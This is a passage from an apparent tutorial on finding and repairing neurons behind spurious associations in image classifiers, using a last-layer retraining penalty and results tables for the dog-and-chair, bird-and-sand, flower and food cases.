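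We don't yet know whether neuron B is responsible for the errors, so we set its activation to zero and leave the photographs unchanged. If 12 of the 31 misclassified photographs are still labelled cicadas, B is necessary for the other 19 errors, or 61%. Other neurons must be able to produce the remaining 12 without B, so repairing B alone will probably not remove the fault. We would then return to the list of neurons and test the next candidates together with B.

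### Repairing the last layer

Ju and colleagues repair a network by retraining only its last layer on the original training data. Switching a suspect neuron off completely could harm other classes that need it, so they add a penalty on its influence over one class:

ordinary classification loss + λ · |p/p₀ − o|

Here p is the probability of the class, p₀ is its probability when the neuron's activation is set to zero, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The user chooses the target ratio o. A target of 1 means the neuron should no longer affect the class's probability.

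Suppose there are only two classes, cicada and plate, and that their scores are 1 and 3 without neuron B. The probability of cicada is then 12%. B has an activation of 4, with a weight of 1 to cicada and 0.2 to plate. Adding B raises the scores to 5 and 3.8, and the probability of cicada to 77%. The ratio of the probability with B to the probability without it is about 6.4. If B had the same weight to both classes, this ratio would be 1 at any activation.

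Zeroing B's weight to cicada may not be enough. If B's weight to every other class is −0.5, an activation of 4 still gives cicada an advantage of 2 over each of them. The ratio reflects this because the probability depends on all the scores.

Correcting wrong labels in the training data should come first. Otherwise, the ordinary part of the loss will keep reinforcing the association we are trying to remove.

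Ju and colleagues tried their repair on ResNet-18 classifiers that had learned to associate an animal with an object or setting. They tested the classifiers on photographs of the animal without that object or setting. They used a separate tool, which scores named concepts as possible reasons for a mistake, to check whether the association was still among the top three reasons.

| Association | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors blamed on it before | Errors blamed on it after |
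|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and chair | 49.4% | 61.7% | 81.7% | 3.7% |
| Cat and book | 67.6% | 70.3% | 93.5% | 40.5% |
| Bird and sand | 58.5% | 77.8% | 94.4% | 89.3% |
| Dog and water | 39.2% | 42.4% | 85.0% | 41.7% |
| Cat and keyboard | 54.5% | 77.8% | 38.3% | 8.0% |

Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on average. A simpler penalty based only on the neuron's contribution to the one class lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on average, although it did better than the full method for dogs and water.

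The gains were smaller for the waterbird and landbird classifier described earlier. After Ju and colleagues edited the six neurons they had chosen, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 66.0% to 68.4%, while average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.4%. When they chose the saved version with the best accuracy on its weaker class, accuracy on the worst combination reached 72.4%. Some of that extra gain may come from the selection, since they did not report a result for the unrepaired network chosen the same way. A competing method, DISC, reached 83.6%, but it used an additional collection of images of different concepts.

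They also repaired the worst class in a flower classifier and a food classifier, choosing three neurons by eye in each:

| Classifier | Target class | Average over all test images | Lowest accuracy of any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, before | 33.3% | 84.7% | 33.3% |
| Flowers, after | 58.3% | 84.3% | 49.6% |
| Food, before | 43.2% | 82.7% | 43.2% |
| Food, after | 58.0% | 82.2% | 54.0% |

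The food result is more reliable than the flower result. Each food class has 250 test images, so the number of correct answers rose from 108 to 145. The flower percentages are consistent with a gain of only three images, from four to seven correct out of 12. Giving the worst class more weight during training, without looking at any neurons, raised its accuracy to 53.6% on food but did not improve it on flowers.

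These results show that a repair based on visualisations can help, but not how much the pictures contributed. To find out, we could retrain the last layer for the same number of steps without the penalty, and again with the penalty on neurons picked at random from the same ranking. If either control works as well as the repair, we have no evidence that looking at the pictures led to better choices.

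### Re-testing after the repair

A rise in accuracy doesn't show how much of the original fault remains. For birds and sand, the share of errors attributed to sand fell only slightly after the repair, from 94.4% to 89.3%, but there were far fewer errors. If the tool examined all of them, errors with sand among the top reasons fell from 39% of the test photographs to 20%.

The dogs and water example shows the opposite problem. By the same calculation, water-related errors fell from 52% of the photographs to 24%, but accuracy rose by only 3 points, so errors attributed to other causes must have grown from about 9% to 34%. The repair may have replaced one fault with another, or the tool may have assigned similar errors to different concepts. Examining the new failures would help show which happened.

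We should also check every other class. In both the flower and food classifiers, a different class had the lowest accuracy after the repair. The published averages don't show whether that class got worse or was already nearly as weak as the repaired one.

For the fork fault, we would now take the photographs set aside at the start and count how many with forks are still labelled cicadas. We would then check that the network still recognises real cicadas and that no other class has lost accuracy. We would also need to check the new labels for the fork photographs. If they have changed from "cicada" to "grasshopper", the fault remains, with a different wrong label, and we need to rank the neurons again using the new failures.
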